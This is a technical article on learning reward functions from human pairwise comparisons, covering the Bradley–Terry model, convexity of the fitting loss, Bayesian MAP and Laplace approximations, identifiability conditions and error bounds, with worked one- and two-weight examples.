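# Convex optimisation and Bayesian analysis for learning rewards from human comparisons

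## Rewards, comparisons and the two ways of fitting them

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine on tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People compare two behaviours, or two answers to the same question, and say which they prefer. A statistical procedure uses many such comparisons to compute a reward function, which gives each behaviour or answer a number, with higher numbers for better ones. The machine then learns to act in ways that score highly.

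The two established ways of fitting a reward to human comparisons share most of their mathematics. Convex optimisation finds the single reward that agrees best with the recorded choices and, if the problem is convex, guarantees that no better one exists. Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to every candidate reward, which shows how much uncertainty remains after a small number of comparisons.

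### A backflip, and the vocabulary

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot's state at each moment consists of the positions and speeds of its parts. It takes an action, which is a set of forces at its joints, and the simulator computes the next state. A recorded sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the rule by which the robot chooses its actions is its policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer also supplies a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory.

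It is unclear what reward a designer should write for a backflip, so the researchers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward from their choices while the policy trained on that reward and produced new clips to compare. After 900 queries and less than an hour of human time, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

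With language models, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the trajectory usually has a single step.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

The researchers asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten, mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a person judging one item in isolation has to supply their own standard, whereas when judging a pair they can compare the items with each other.

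Comparisons can work better than scores even when the scores are perfect. Christiano and colleagues also fitted rewards to the true total reward of each clip, with no human involved, and on the simulated robots this worked much worse than fitting to comparisons. They attributed the difference to the widely varying scale of the rewards. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards, neither method was consistently better.

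A comparison carries at most one bit of information, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a model trained on so little per comparison can easily credit the wrong feature of a behaviour. Graded comparisons carry more because they also record how strong a preference is, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites evidence that they outperform plain ones. Comparisons also take longer to give than absolute labels. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) accounts for this by plotting performance against minutes of human time, and after 20 minutes every comparison-based method was still considerably ahead of the label-based one.

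People also disagree with each other. In two language-model projects that Kaufmann and colleagues review, pairs of researchers agreed on about 73% of summary comparisons, and pairs of screened labellers agreed about as often when comparing answers to instructions. A usable model of human choice therefore has to give the probability of each choice.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its alternatives

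Most work uses the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers $A$ and $B$ it assumes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers $A$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. If every pair had the same gap, two people choosing independently would agree 73% of the time at a gap of about 1.6.

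The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no probability. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to an added constant. Because a reward of 5 means nothing on its own, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a learned reward by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. Doubling every reward does change the probabilities, because it makes the imagined person more decisive. Some authors add a separate parameter for decisiveness, but comparisons alone cannot separate it from the scale of the reward, and the standard model sets it to 1.

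For trajectories, the model uses the summed reward:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^1_t, a^1_t) - \sum_t r(s^2_t, a^2_t)\Big).$$

Here a constant added to the reward of every step cancels only if the two clips have the same number of steps. The person gives one verdict on the whole clip, and working out which moment decided it is called the temporal credit assignment problem.

The mathematics is simplest with a linear reward, $r(\tau) = w^\top \phi(\tau)$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is a fixed list of features and $w$ the weights to learn. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019), the features count how often a trajectory visits each state-action pair, so the weights are the rewards of those pairs. The probability that $\tau_1$ is preferred to $\tau_2$ becomes $\sigma(w^\top x)$, where $x = \phi(\tau_1) -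 \phi(\tau_2)$ is the feature difference. Whatever the two trajectories have in common cancels in $x$, so the comparison gives no information about it.

Other functions can replace $\sigma$, provided they increase with the gap and treat the two options symmetrically. The probit, or Thurstone–Mosteller, model uses the cumulative normal distribution. The linear model uses $\tfrac12(1+t)$, cut off at 0 and 1.

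| Reward gap | Logistic | Probit | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The logistic and probit curves nearly coincide when the probit scale is stretched by a factor of about 1.7, so much of the difference between them is a matter of units. The linear model is fundamentally different because it makes choosing the worse option impossible when the gap exceeds 1, so one accidental answer can rule out the correct reward. Theorists like it because the average answer is a linear function of the weights for gaps up to 1. Novoseller and colleagues assume it to prove their guarantee.

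### The best fit, and when it is easy to find

Let $x_i$ now be the features of the option the person chose in comparison $i$ minus those of the rejected one. If the $n$ choices are independent, the negative log-likelihood under Bradley–Terry is

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-w^\top x_i}\big).$$

The weights that minimise $L$ make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so they are the maximum likelihood estimate. A pair has a loss of 0.69 if its two options have equal reward. If the rewards differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the chosen option has the higher reward and 2.13 when it has the lower one, so the pairs that the reward ranks wrongly influence the weights most. Minimising $L$ is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs.

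How hard the minimisation is depends on the shape of $L$. A function $f$ is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph:

$$f\big(\lambda u + (1-\lambda) v\big) \le \lambda f(u) + (1-\lambda) f(v) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, so an algorithm that only moves downhill cannot get stuck at a worse minimum. With a linear reward, $L$ is convex under all three models in the table, but small changes to a model can make it non-convex. For example, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes however large the difference in reward. The loss for a badly wrong prediction then levels off at about 3, and a convex curve cannot rise and then level off. Their problem was already non-convex, though, because they used a neural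 network for the reward.

A convex function may still have a flat valley floor with many equally good minima. Strong convexity rules that out. It requires a constant $m > 0$ such that

$$f(v) \ge f(u) + \nabla f(u)^\top (v-u) + \frac{m}{2}\lVert v-u \rVert^2,$$

which means that $f$ curves upward at least as steeply as a fixed parabola, in every direction. The minimum is then unique, and any weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest value lie within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/m}$ of it.

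The curvature of the logistic loss shrinks as the reward gap grows, from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.007 at a gap of 5. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) therefore limits the size of the weights and the feature differences, which keeps the gaps in the range where the loss still curves. These limits are not enough if no comparison gives information about some direction of the weights, because $L$ is flat along that direction. Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ with $\lambda > 0$ supplies the missing curvature, and *Dueling RL* (2021) fits trajectory preferences with a regularised likelihood of this kind.

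### Prior, posterior and the most probable reward

The Bayesian route starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights before anyone has answered a question. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability of the recorded answers to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sigma(w^\top x_i).$$

The update can be done one answer at a time, using each posterior as the prior for the next comparison. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) does this, starting from a uniform prior, and samples rewards from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits weights in proportion to their probability.

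The peak of the posterior is the MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori), the single most probable reward. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives

$$w_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\min_w \big[ L(w) - \log p(w) \big].$$

This is the earlier minimisation with one extra term. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $s^2$ for each weight, the extra term is $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2s^2$ plus a constant, which is the penalty above with $\lambda = 1/s^2$. If the prior is uniform over a ball, the MAP estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate restricted to that ball, which is the estimator Yao and colleagues start from. With either prior and a linear reward, the posterior is log-concave, meaning its logarithm is concave. The posterior therefore has no separate peaks, and convex optimisation finds its maximum.

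Optimisation alone finds the rewards that best fit the comparisons, but doesn't measure how uncertain those rewards are. If someone repeated every comparison a hundred times and got the same split of answers, the maximum likelihood estimate would stay the same, while the posterior would become roughly ten times narrower.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

Papers on this subject use "sparse" in two unrelated senses, one about a shortage of data and the other about the reward itself. Novoseller and colleagues call preference information sparse because a pair of trajectories often yields just one bit. Fang and colleagues call comparisons sparse when people have judged only a small share of the possible pairs. Yao and colleagues call a reward sparse if at most $k$ of its $d$ weights are nonzero. Their example is a phone buyer who cares about price, camera and interface design, and hardly at all about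 where the phone was made.

Having few comparisons doesn't imply having few non-zero weights, or the reverse. Someone who cares about hundreds of things may give only ten comparisons. But when few weights are non-zero, fewer comparisons suffice. Yao and colleagues show that if only $k$ of the $d$ weights are non-zero, the best achievable error from $n$ comparisons shrinks like $k\log(d/k)/n$ instead of $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerator falls from 1,000 to about 46, ignoring constants.

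Reinforcement learning researchers also call feedback sparse when it arrives rarely within a task. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the word this way for robot data with only a success-or-failure label per trajectory.

### From handwriting specimens to language models

The statistical study of comparisons is much older than its use in training machines. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to place things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings on a numerical scale. He noted that the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He therefore assumed that the impression each specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression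 at the time. In the simplest of his five cases, the impressions of all specimens vary equally, and the proportion of wins directly gives the distance between two specimens. If 84% of judgements favour the first specimen, it lies 1.41 standard deviations of a single specimen's impressions above the second.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the logistic version in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions gives the same formula if the fluctuations follow a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one. Elo chess ratings use the same idea, since the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

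Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when groups led by Akrour and by Cheng introduced it independently. Both groups used comparisons to improve a policy directly, without an intermediate reward function. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues took a Bayesian approach, computing a MAP estimate of the policy a user had in mind, but they tested it with a simulated user that drew its answers from their own model. Other early systems assumed that rewards were linear in hand-coded features and handled only small problems.

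Christiano and colleagues replaced the linear reward with neural networks. In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents improved on most of them, but in Qbert they never got past the first level.

Current reward models for language models keep the 1952 likelihood. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a linear map from the last internal state to one number. For a prompt $q$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

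$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(q, y_w) - r_\theta(q, y_l)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of the network, from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of them.

The formula is still convex in the reward gap, but the gap is no longer a linear function of the parameters, and the full fitting problem is not convex. Feng and Pilanci (2026) point out in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* that even a two-layer network leads to a non-convex problem. This follows from a symmetry in the network. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, does not change the function the network computes, so a best fit has an equally good counterpart elsewhere in parameter space. Halfway between these two fits, the two units are identical and the network generally fits worse. In a convex problem, the halfway point would fit just as well.

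Training such a reward model can therefore find a good fit, but without proof that it is the best one, and the posterior can have many separate peaks. Freezing all parameters below the final linear map makes the fitting problem convex again, because the reward is then a weight vector multiplied by fixed features.

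## A worked example: three comparisons fitted by optimisation and by Bayes' rule

Freezing every layer of a network except the last makes the reward linear in the remaining weights. A short proof then shows that the fitting problem is convex and that the posterior has no separate peaks. The proof holds for any number of weights, but an example with one weight and three comparisons is enough to show most of the difficulties.

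### The slope and curvature of the loss

Write $t_i = w^\top x_i$ for the reward gap in favour of the option the person chose in comparison $i$. That comparison adds $\log(1+e^{-t_i})$ to the loss, a function of $t_i$ with slope $-(1-\sigma(t_i))$ and curvature $\sigma(t_i)(1-\sigma(t_i))$. The chain rule then gives the gradient and the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\nabla L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^n \big(1-\sigma(t_i)\big)\,x_i, \qquad \nabla^2 L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(t_i)\big(1-\sigma(t_i)\big)\,x_i x_i^\top .$$

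The factor $1-\sigma(t_i)$ is the probability, under the current weights, of the choice the person did not make. A step down the gradient moves the weights towards the features of the chosen options, and the least expected choices have the most influence. At the minimum, the contributions from all the comparisons sum to zero. If every item has its own weight, each item's expected number of wins then equals its actual number, as Butler and Whelan (2000) recall in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

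The outer product $x_i x_i^\top$ is a square matrix containing the product of every two entries of $x_i$. Along any direction $v$, the curvature of the loss is

$$v^\top \nabla^2 L(w)\, v = \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma(t_i)\big(1-\sigma(t_i)\big)\,(v^\top x_i)^2 \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Each term is a positive number times a square, so the loss never curves downwards in any direction, whatever the weights. For a function with second derivatives, this is equivalent to convexity.

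Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) derive the same Hessian in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* and use it to show that limiting the reward gaps guarantees a minimum curvature. If no gap exceeds $G$, each factor $\sigma(t_i)(1-\sigma(t_i))$ is at least $1/(2+e^{G}+e^{-G})$.

Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of $x_i$ but doesn't change the Hessian. So at given weights, the curvature depends on which pairs people compared, not on their answers.

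### Two wins and one loss

Suppose answer A cites a source and answer B does not, and a single feature records this, with $\phi(A)=1$ and $\phi(B)=0$. The weight $w$ is then the reward gap between the two answers. Three people compare them, and two prefer A. The loss and its derivatives are

$$L(w) = 2\log(1+e^{-w}) + \log(1+e^{w}), \quad L'(w) = 3\sigma(w)-2, \quad L''(w) = 3\sigma(w)\big(1-\sigma(w)\big).$$

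The slope is zero where $\sigma(w)=2/3$, so the maximum likelihood estimate is $w=\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. At this weight, the model's predicted probability of a win equals the observed share of wins.

Under a flat prior, which treats all values of $w$ alike, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, so it peaks at the value of $w$ that minimises $L(w)$. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on this peak. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian is a parabola, and the negative logarithm of the posterior is close to a parabola near the peak. The Gaussian's variance is the inverse of the curvature of $L$ at the peak. With several weights, its covariance matrix is the inverse of the Hessian of $L$ there.

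Here the curvature is $3\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, so the variance is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.22. The central 95% of the Gaussian runs from −1.71 to 3.09, which corresponds to A winning between 15% and 96% of the time. This range includes 50%, so three comparisons do not settle which answer people prefer.

### Three wins, and what a prior adds

If all three people prefer A, the loss is $3\log(1+e^{-w})$, which is 2.08 at $w=0$, 0.38 at $w=2$ and 0.02 at $w=5$. The loss is convex, but it keeps falling as $w$ grows, so it has no minimum and no finite maximum likelihood estimate exists. Each step of Newton's method jumps to the bottom of the parabola with the same slope and curvature as the loss. Starting from 0, it goes to 2, 3.1 and 4.2, and continues in steps of slightly more than 1 for as long as it runs. Butler and Whelan remark that when a fitting procedure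 for comparisons reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because no finite estimate exists. The flat prior also fails, because the likelihood approaches 1 as $w$ grows, so the area under it is infinite and it cannot be scaled into a probability distribution.

A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $s^2$ for each weight solves both problems. The function to minimise is then the loss plus the quadratic penalty derived earlier:

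$$V(w) = L(w) + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2s^2}, \qquad \nabla^2 V(w) = \nabla^2 L(w) + \frac{1}{s^2} I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The curvature is now at least $1/s^2$ in every direction, so $V$ has exactly one minimum, the MAP estimate, and the posterior, which is proportional to $e^{-V}$, is log-concave.

For the three wins and a standard normal prior ($s=1$), the slope of $V$ is $w - 3(1-\sigma(w))$, which is zero at about 0.88. Starting from zero, Newton's method now reaches this point in two steps, first to 0.857 and then to 0.880. The curvature there is 1.62, so the Laplace standard deviation is about 0.79.

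Much of this answer comes from the prior. With $s=10$ instead of 1, the MAP estimate rises from 0.88 to 4.2, and A's predicted chance of winning rises from 71% to 99%. Unanimous answers are evidence that $w$ is positive, but they put no upper limit on it. With two wins and one loss, the same change of prior moves the estimate only from 0.29 to 0.68, because the loss makes very large weights unlikely.

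### A feature that never differs

Now add a second feature, politeness, on which A and B score the same. The feature differences become $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and with two wins and one loss the Hessian at the best fit is

$$\nabla^2 L = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss does not depend on the politeness weight. If the priors for the two weights are independent, the posterior for the politeness weight is therefore the same as its prior. Under standard normal priors, its MAP estimate is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The estimate of 0 comes from the prior and is not evidence that people are indifferent to politeness. If the prior makes the two weights dependent, the answers do shift the politeness weight, but only through that assumed dependence.

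Features that always differ together cause a similar problem. Suppose A is also the longer answer, so that the feature difference is $(1,1)$ whenever A wins. The comparisons then depend only on the sum of the two weights. After three wins and with standard normal priors, the MAP estimate is 0.65 for both source and length. A reward that gave 1.3 to length and nothing to the source would fit the three comparisons equally well. In general, the comparisons leave the weights undetermined along every direction $v$ with $v^\top x_i = 0$ for all $i$, and asking more people about the same pair does not resolve this.

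### When a finite estimate exists

Albert and Anderson worked out in 1984 when logistic regression has a finite maximum likelihood estimate, and Butler and Whelan applied their result to comparisons. Look for a direction $v$ in which no chosen option scores lower than the option it beat, and at least one scores higher:

$$v^\top x_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } i, \qquad v^\top x_i > 0 \ \text{ for some } i .$$

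If such a direction exists, moving along it keeps lowering the loss, so there is no finite estimate. If some direction makes the inequality strict for every comparison, the data are completely separable and the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. The simplest example is three wins for A. If no such direction exists, there is a finite estimate, and it is unique if the feature differences also span the whole space of weights.

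For items that each have their own weight, Ford found an equivalent condition in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must have won at least one comparison against the other. Butler and Whelan check this with a graph that has an arrow from each winner to the item it beat. The estimate is finite and unique only if there is a path along the arrows from every item to every other. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, C and D have done the same, and A has beaten C in the only comparison between the two pairs. The fitted probability that A beats B is one half, but the fitted probability that B beats D is 1, although nobody compared B with D.

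Bong and Rinaldo (2021) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if two groups of items are never compared with each other, no amount of data can rank one group against the other. Even on a connected graph, Ford's condition can only be checked after the comparisons are answered, so they looked for a guarantee that applies beforehand. They take the expected Hessian per comparison at the true rewards and find its smallest curvature, excluding the direction that adds a constant to every reward. If that curvature is at least $2\ln d/n$ for $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, Ford's condition fails with probability at most $2/\sqrt d$.

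For 100 answers with a largest reward gap of 4, this means comparing every pair six times is enough for at least an 80% chance of a finite estimate. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a cruder argument, which requires wins in both directions for every compared pair. That is sufficient on a connected graph, but the resulting bound requires about 600 comparisons per pair for the same chance. Most of the difference comes from pairs with a large gap, where upsets are rare and Ford's condition doesn't require them.

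In language-model data, people normally compare answers to the same prompt, so a graph of answers has at least as many separate pieces as there are prompts. If each answer had its own weight, we could not use the comparisons to rank an answer to one prompt against an answer to another. A reward built on shared features makes this possible if the features mean the same thing for each prompt.

Some data sets are separable by design. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies the common practice of generating $N$ answers to a prompt and pairing the best with either the worst or a random other one. If the labeller ranks the answers perfectly, the better one wins every comparison, so even with infinite data the loss has no finite minimiser unless the set of allowed rewards is bounded. A larger $N$ also leaves fewer comparisons connecting middling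 answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), by the same researchers, shows that this connectedness and the size of the reward gaps govern how efficiently a reward can be learned.

### Shift and scale

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, even when the data set is perfectly connected. Theorists usually fix it by convention, for example by making the rewards sum to zero. When all comparisons are between answers to the same prompt, a constant added to all the rewards for that prompt cancels, so Pukdee and colleagues identify their reward only up to a separate constant for each prompt. A reward of 3 for an answer to one prompt and 2 for an answer to another therefore doesn't mean that the first answer is better.

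Comparing trajectories leaves more freedom in the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. Along a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the starting state $s_0$. If $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount and no comparison changes.

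They prove that with logistic choices and unlimited data, comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to this kind of shaping and arbitrary changes on unreachable transitions. If people can also compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, only the rewards of impossible transitions remain undetermined. The empty fragment supplies the missing zero point because its return is zero.

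Comparisons can reveal the scale of the reward only because people are inconsistent. If everyone always chose the option with the higher reward, multiplying the reward by any positive number would leave the predicted choices unchanged. With logistic noise, a win rate of two thirds indicates a reward gap of 0.69, and a win rate of nine tenths indicates a gap of 2.2. Noisy comparisons therefore leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones, although Skalse and colleagues stress that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

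Adding the same constant to all returns, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, does not change which policy is best. But noiseless comparisons give only the ranking of trajectories, which is generally not enough to find the best policy in a random environment, even with infinite data. For example, an agent choosing between a certain middling result and a coin toss between the best and the worst needs to know how far apart the three returns are.

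### Sampling the posterior, and approximating it

Many uses of a posterior require samples from it, and log-concavity makes these easier to draw. On the straight line between any two rewards, a log-concave density never falls below the lower of its values at the two ends. A random walk can therefore move between any two plausible rewards without crossing an improbable region, whereas if the density has separate peaks, the walk may stay near one of them for a very long time. Some algorithms sample from log-concave densities in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of weights.

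For three wins and a standard normal prior, rejection sampling is enough. It draws $w$ from the prior and keeps it with probability $\sigma(w)^3$, the likelihood of the three answers. About 19% of the draws are kept, and these follow the posterior exactly. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that this does not scale because the share of accepted draws typically shrinks exponentially with the number of weights. A grid also scales badly, since 100 points per weight means $10^{20}$ points for ten weights.

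The Laplace approximation needs only the peak and the Hessian, so it is cheap enough for researchers to use even on language-model reward models. In the one-weight example it can be checked against the exact posterior:

| Wins for A–B | Prior | Peak | Laplace standard deviation | Exact mean | Exact standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | flat | 0.69 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| 20–10 | flat | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
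| 2–1 | standard normal | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 3–0 | standard normal | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

With three comparisons and a flat prior, the Gaussian approximation is clearly too narrow. Only one answer counts against large positive weights, while two count against large negative ones, so the posterior has a longer tail on the right. Its exact central 95% range is −1.67 to 4.36, but the approximation's range ends at 3.09. Ten times as many comparisons nearly remove the error. So does the standard normal prior, because it is Gaussian and contributes most of the curvature.

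*The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) derives a correction for this kind of skew. With one weight, it shifts the mean by $-V'''/(2V''^2)$, with the derivatives taken at the peak. For two wins, one loss and a flat prior, the shift is 0.25, which moves the estimated mean from 0.69 to 0.94, closer to the exact value of 1.00.

With $d$ weights the approximation needs far more data. Katsevich shows for a logistic regression model that the error is at least proportional to $d/\sqrt n$, so $n$ generally has to be much larger than $d^2$. Ten weights would need well over 100 comparisons, and a thousand weights well over a million. The theory also requires a single peak with positive curvature in every direction, and the peak must lie in the interior of the allowed set. A uniform prior over a ball can violate this last condition, because with separable data the most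 probable reward lies on the edge of the ball.

Experiments outside preference learning show the same weakness. *Expectation-Propagation for Bayesian Empirical Likelihood Inference* (2025) fitted a logistic regression to component damage on 23 space-shuttle missions, although with a different kind of likelihood from the one used here. The posterior was skewed, and the Laplace approximation performed poorly. In simulations with a one-weight Poisson model and sample sizes from 15 to 145, *Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions* (2024) found that quadrupling the data roughly halved the error of the ordinary Laplace approximation and roughly quartered that of a version corrected for skew. With only a few dozen comparisons, it is therefore safer to sample from the posterior, or at least to correct for skew.

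### What changes with a neural reward

When the reward is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, the gap $t_i(\theta)$ is no longer linear in them, and the Hessian gains a second term:

$$\nabla^2 L = \sum_i \sigma(t_i)\big(1-\sigma(t_i)\big)\,\nabla t_i \nabla t_i^\top \;-\; \sum_i \big(1-\sigma(t_i)\big)\,\nabla^2 t_i .$$

The outer products still contribute only upward curvature, but the new term can have either sign. It vanishes for a linear reward, because $\nabla^2 t_i$ is then zero.

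A network with two parameters is enough to show the effect. Replace the weight $w$ by a product $ab$, as if the feature passed through one hidden unit, and give $a$ and $b$ standard normal priors. After three wins for A, the function to minimise is

$$V(a,b) = 3\log(1+e^{-ab}) + \tfrac12(a^2+b^2).$$

It has two minima, at $a=b=0.83$ and at $a=b=-0.83$, both with a value of 1.91. Halfway between them, at $a=b=0$, the value is higher, at 2.08, so the function is not convex. The slope is also zero there, so gradient descent started at exactly that point never moves.

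The posterior has two peaks, and a Laplace approximation at one of them leaves out half of the probability. This does little harm here because both peaks give the same reward gap of 0.69, but in a large network, different peaks can represent different rewards. Strengthening the prior does not necessarily help. In this example, a prior variance below two thirds merges the two peaks into one at $a=b=0$, where the estimated reward does not depend on the answers.

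Without a prior, the best fits to two wins and one loss form curves instead of a point, because multiplying $a$ by any nonzero number and dividing $b$ by the same number changes no prediction. The Hessian has a flat direction all along those curves, so it has no inverse and the Laplace approximation does not exist. Separable data are also harder to avoid with a network. A network that ranks every training pair correctly can always lower the loss further by scaling up its last layer, just as $w$ grew without limit in the three-win example.

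The Bradley–Terry loss remains a reasonable objective. Zhu and colleagues show that if people choose as the model assumes, the true parameters are a global minimum of the loss with infinite data, even for a nonlinear reward. But their error bound for nonlinear rewards contains a term that does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows.

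## A linear reward fitted to a fixed data set: why a good fit can still give a bad policy

That extra term disappears when the reward is linear, and Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the fitted weights for any number of comparisons. Their bound mainly concerns the pairs that people compared, but a policy trained on the reward can choose answers that rarely appear in those pairs. They give an example in which the fit becomes arbitrarily good as the data grow, but the policy's average loss never falls below 0.1.

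### The error bound

The data set consists of $n$ pairs of answers, collected in advance, with one human choice per pair. The features are known and stay fixed during fitting, and no feature vector is longer than $L$. The true weights $w^*$ are no longer than $B$ and sum to zero, and the fit considers only weights that meet both conditions. Finally, people choose independently and exactly as the Bradley–Terry model with weights $w^*$ predicts. Under these assumptions, the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat w$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

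$$\lVert \hat w - w^* \rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top .$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, $C$ is a constant the paper doesn't specify, and $\gamma$ is the smallest curvature the logistic loss can have. The bound holds for any $\lambda > 0$, which handles directions that no comparison gives information about.

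The norm on the left depends on the data. For $\lambda = 0$ it is

$$\lVert v \rVert_\Sigma^2 = v^\top \Sigma\, v = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (v^\top x_i)^2 ,$$

so $\lVert \hat w - w^*\rVert_\Sigma$ is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps on the compared pairs. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound on this error. But if only a few comparisons inform on some direction of the weights, an error in that direction barely counts, and if none do, it doesn't count at all.

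The proof combines the curvature of the loss with the size of its gradient at the true weights. Let $\ell = L(w)/n$ be the average loss and $\Delta = \hat w - w^*$ the error. The Hessian of $\ell$ is at least $\gamma\Sigma$ in every direction, so

$$\ell(\hat w) \ge \ell(w^*) + \nabla \ell(w^*)^\top \Delta + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert_\Sigma^2 .$$

The estimate fits the data at least as well as the true weights do, so $\ell(\hat w) \le \ell(w^*)$. Rearranging and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

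$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert_\Sigma^2 \le -\nabla\ell(w^*)^\top\Delta \le \lVert\nabla\ell(w^*)\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_\Sigma ,$$

and therefore the error is at most $2/\gamma$ times the size of the gradient at the true weights.

If the model is right, that gradient is entirely sampling noise. Each comparison adds its feature difference multiplied by the gap between the person's choice (1 or 0) and the true probability of a 1, and this gap averages to zero. The expected squared size of the gradient is at most $d/4n$, and by a concentration inequality it is rarely much larger. The typical error is therefore at most about $\tfrac1\gamma\sqrt{d/n}$. If people do not follow the model, the average gradient at $w^*$ is generally not zero, and more data does not remove the resulting error.

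### What the curvature constant costs

Two feature vectors of length $L$ can differ by $2L$, so the largest possible reward gap is $2LB$ and

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB}} .$$

The lemma as printed has $LB$ in the exponents, but its proof gives $2LB$. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) also uses $2LB$.

| $LB$ | $1/\gamma$ with $2LB$ | $1/\gamma$ as printed |
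|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 57 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 22,028 | 150 |

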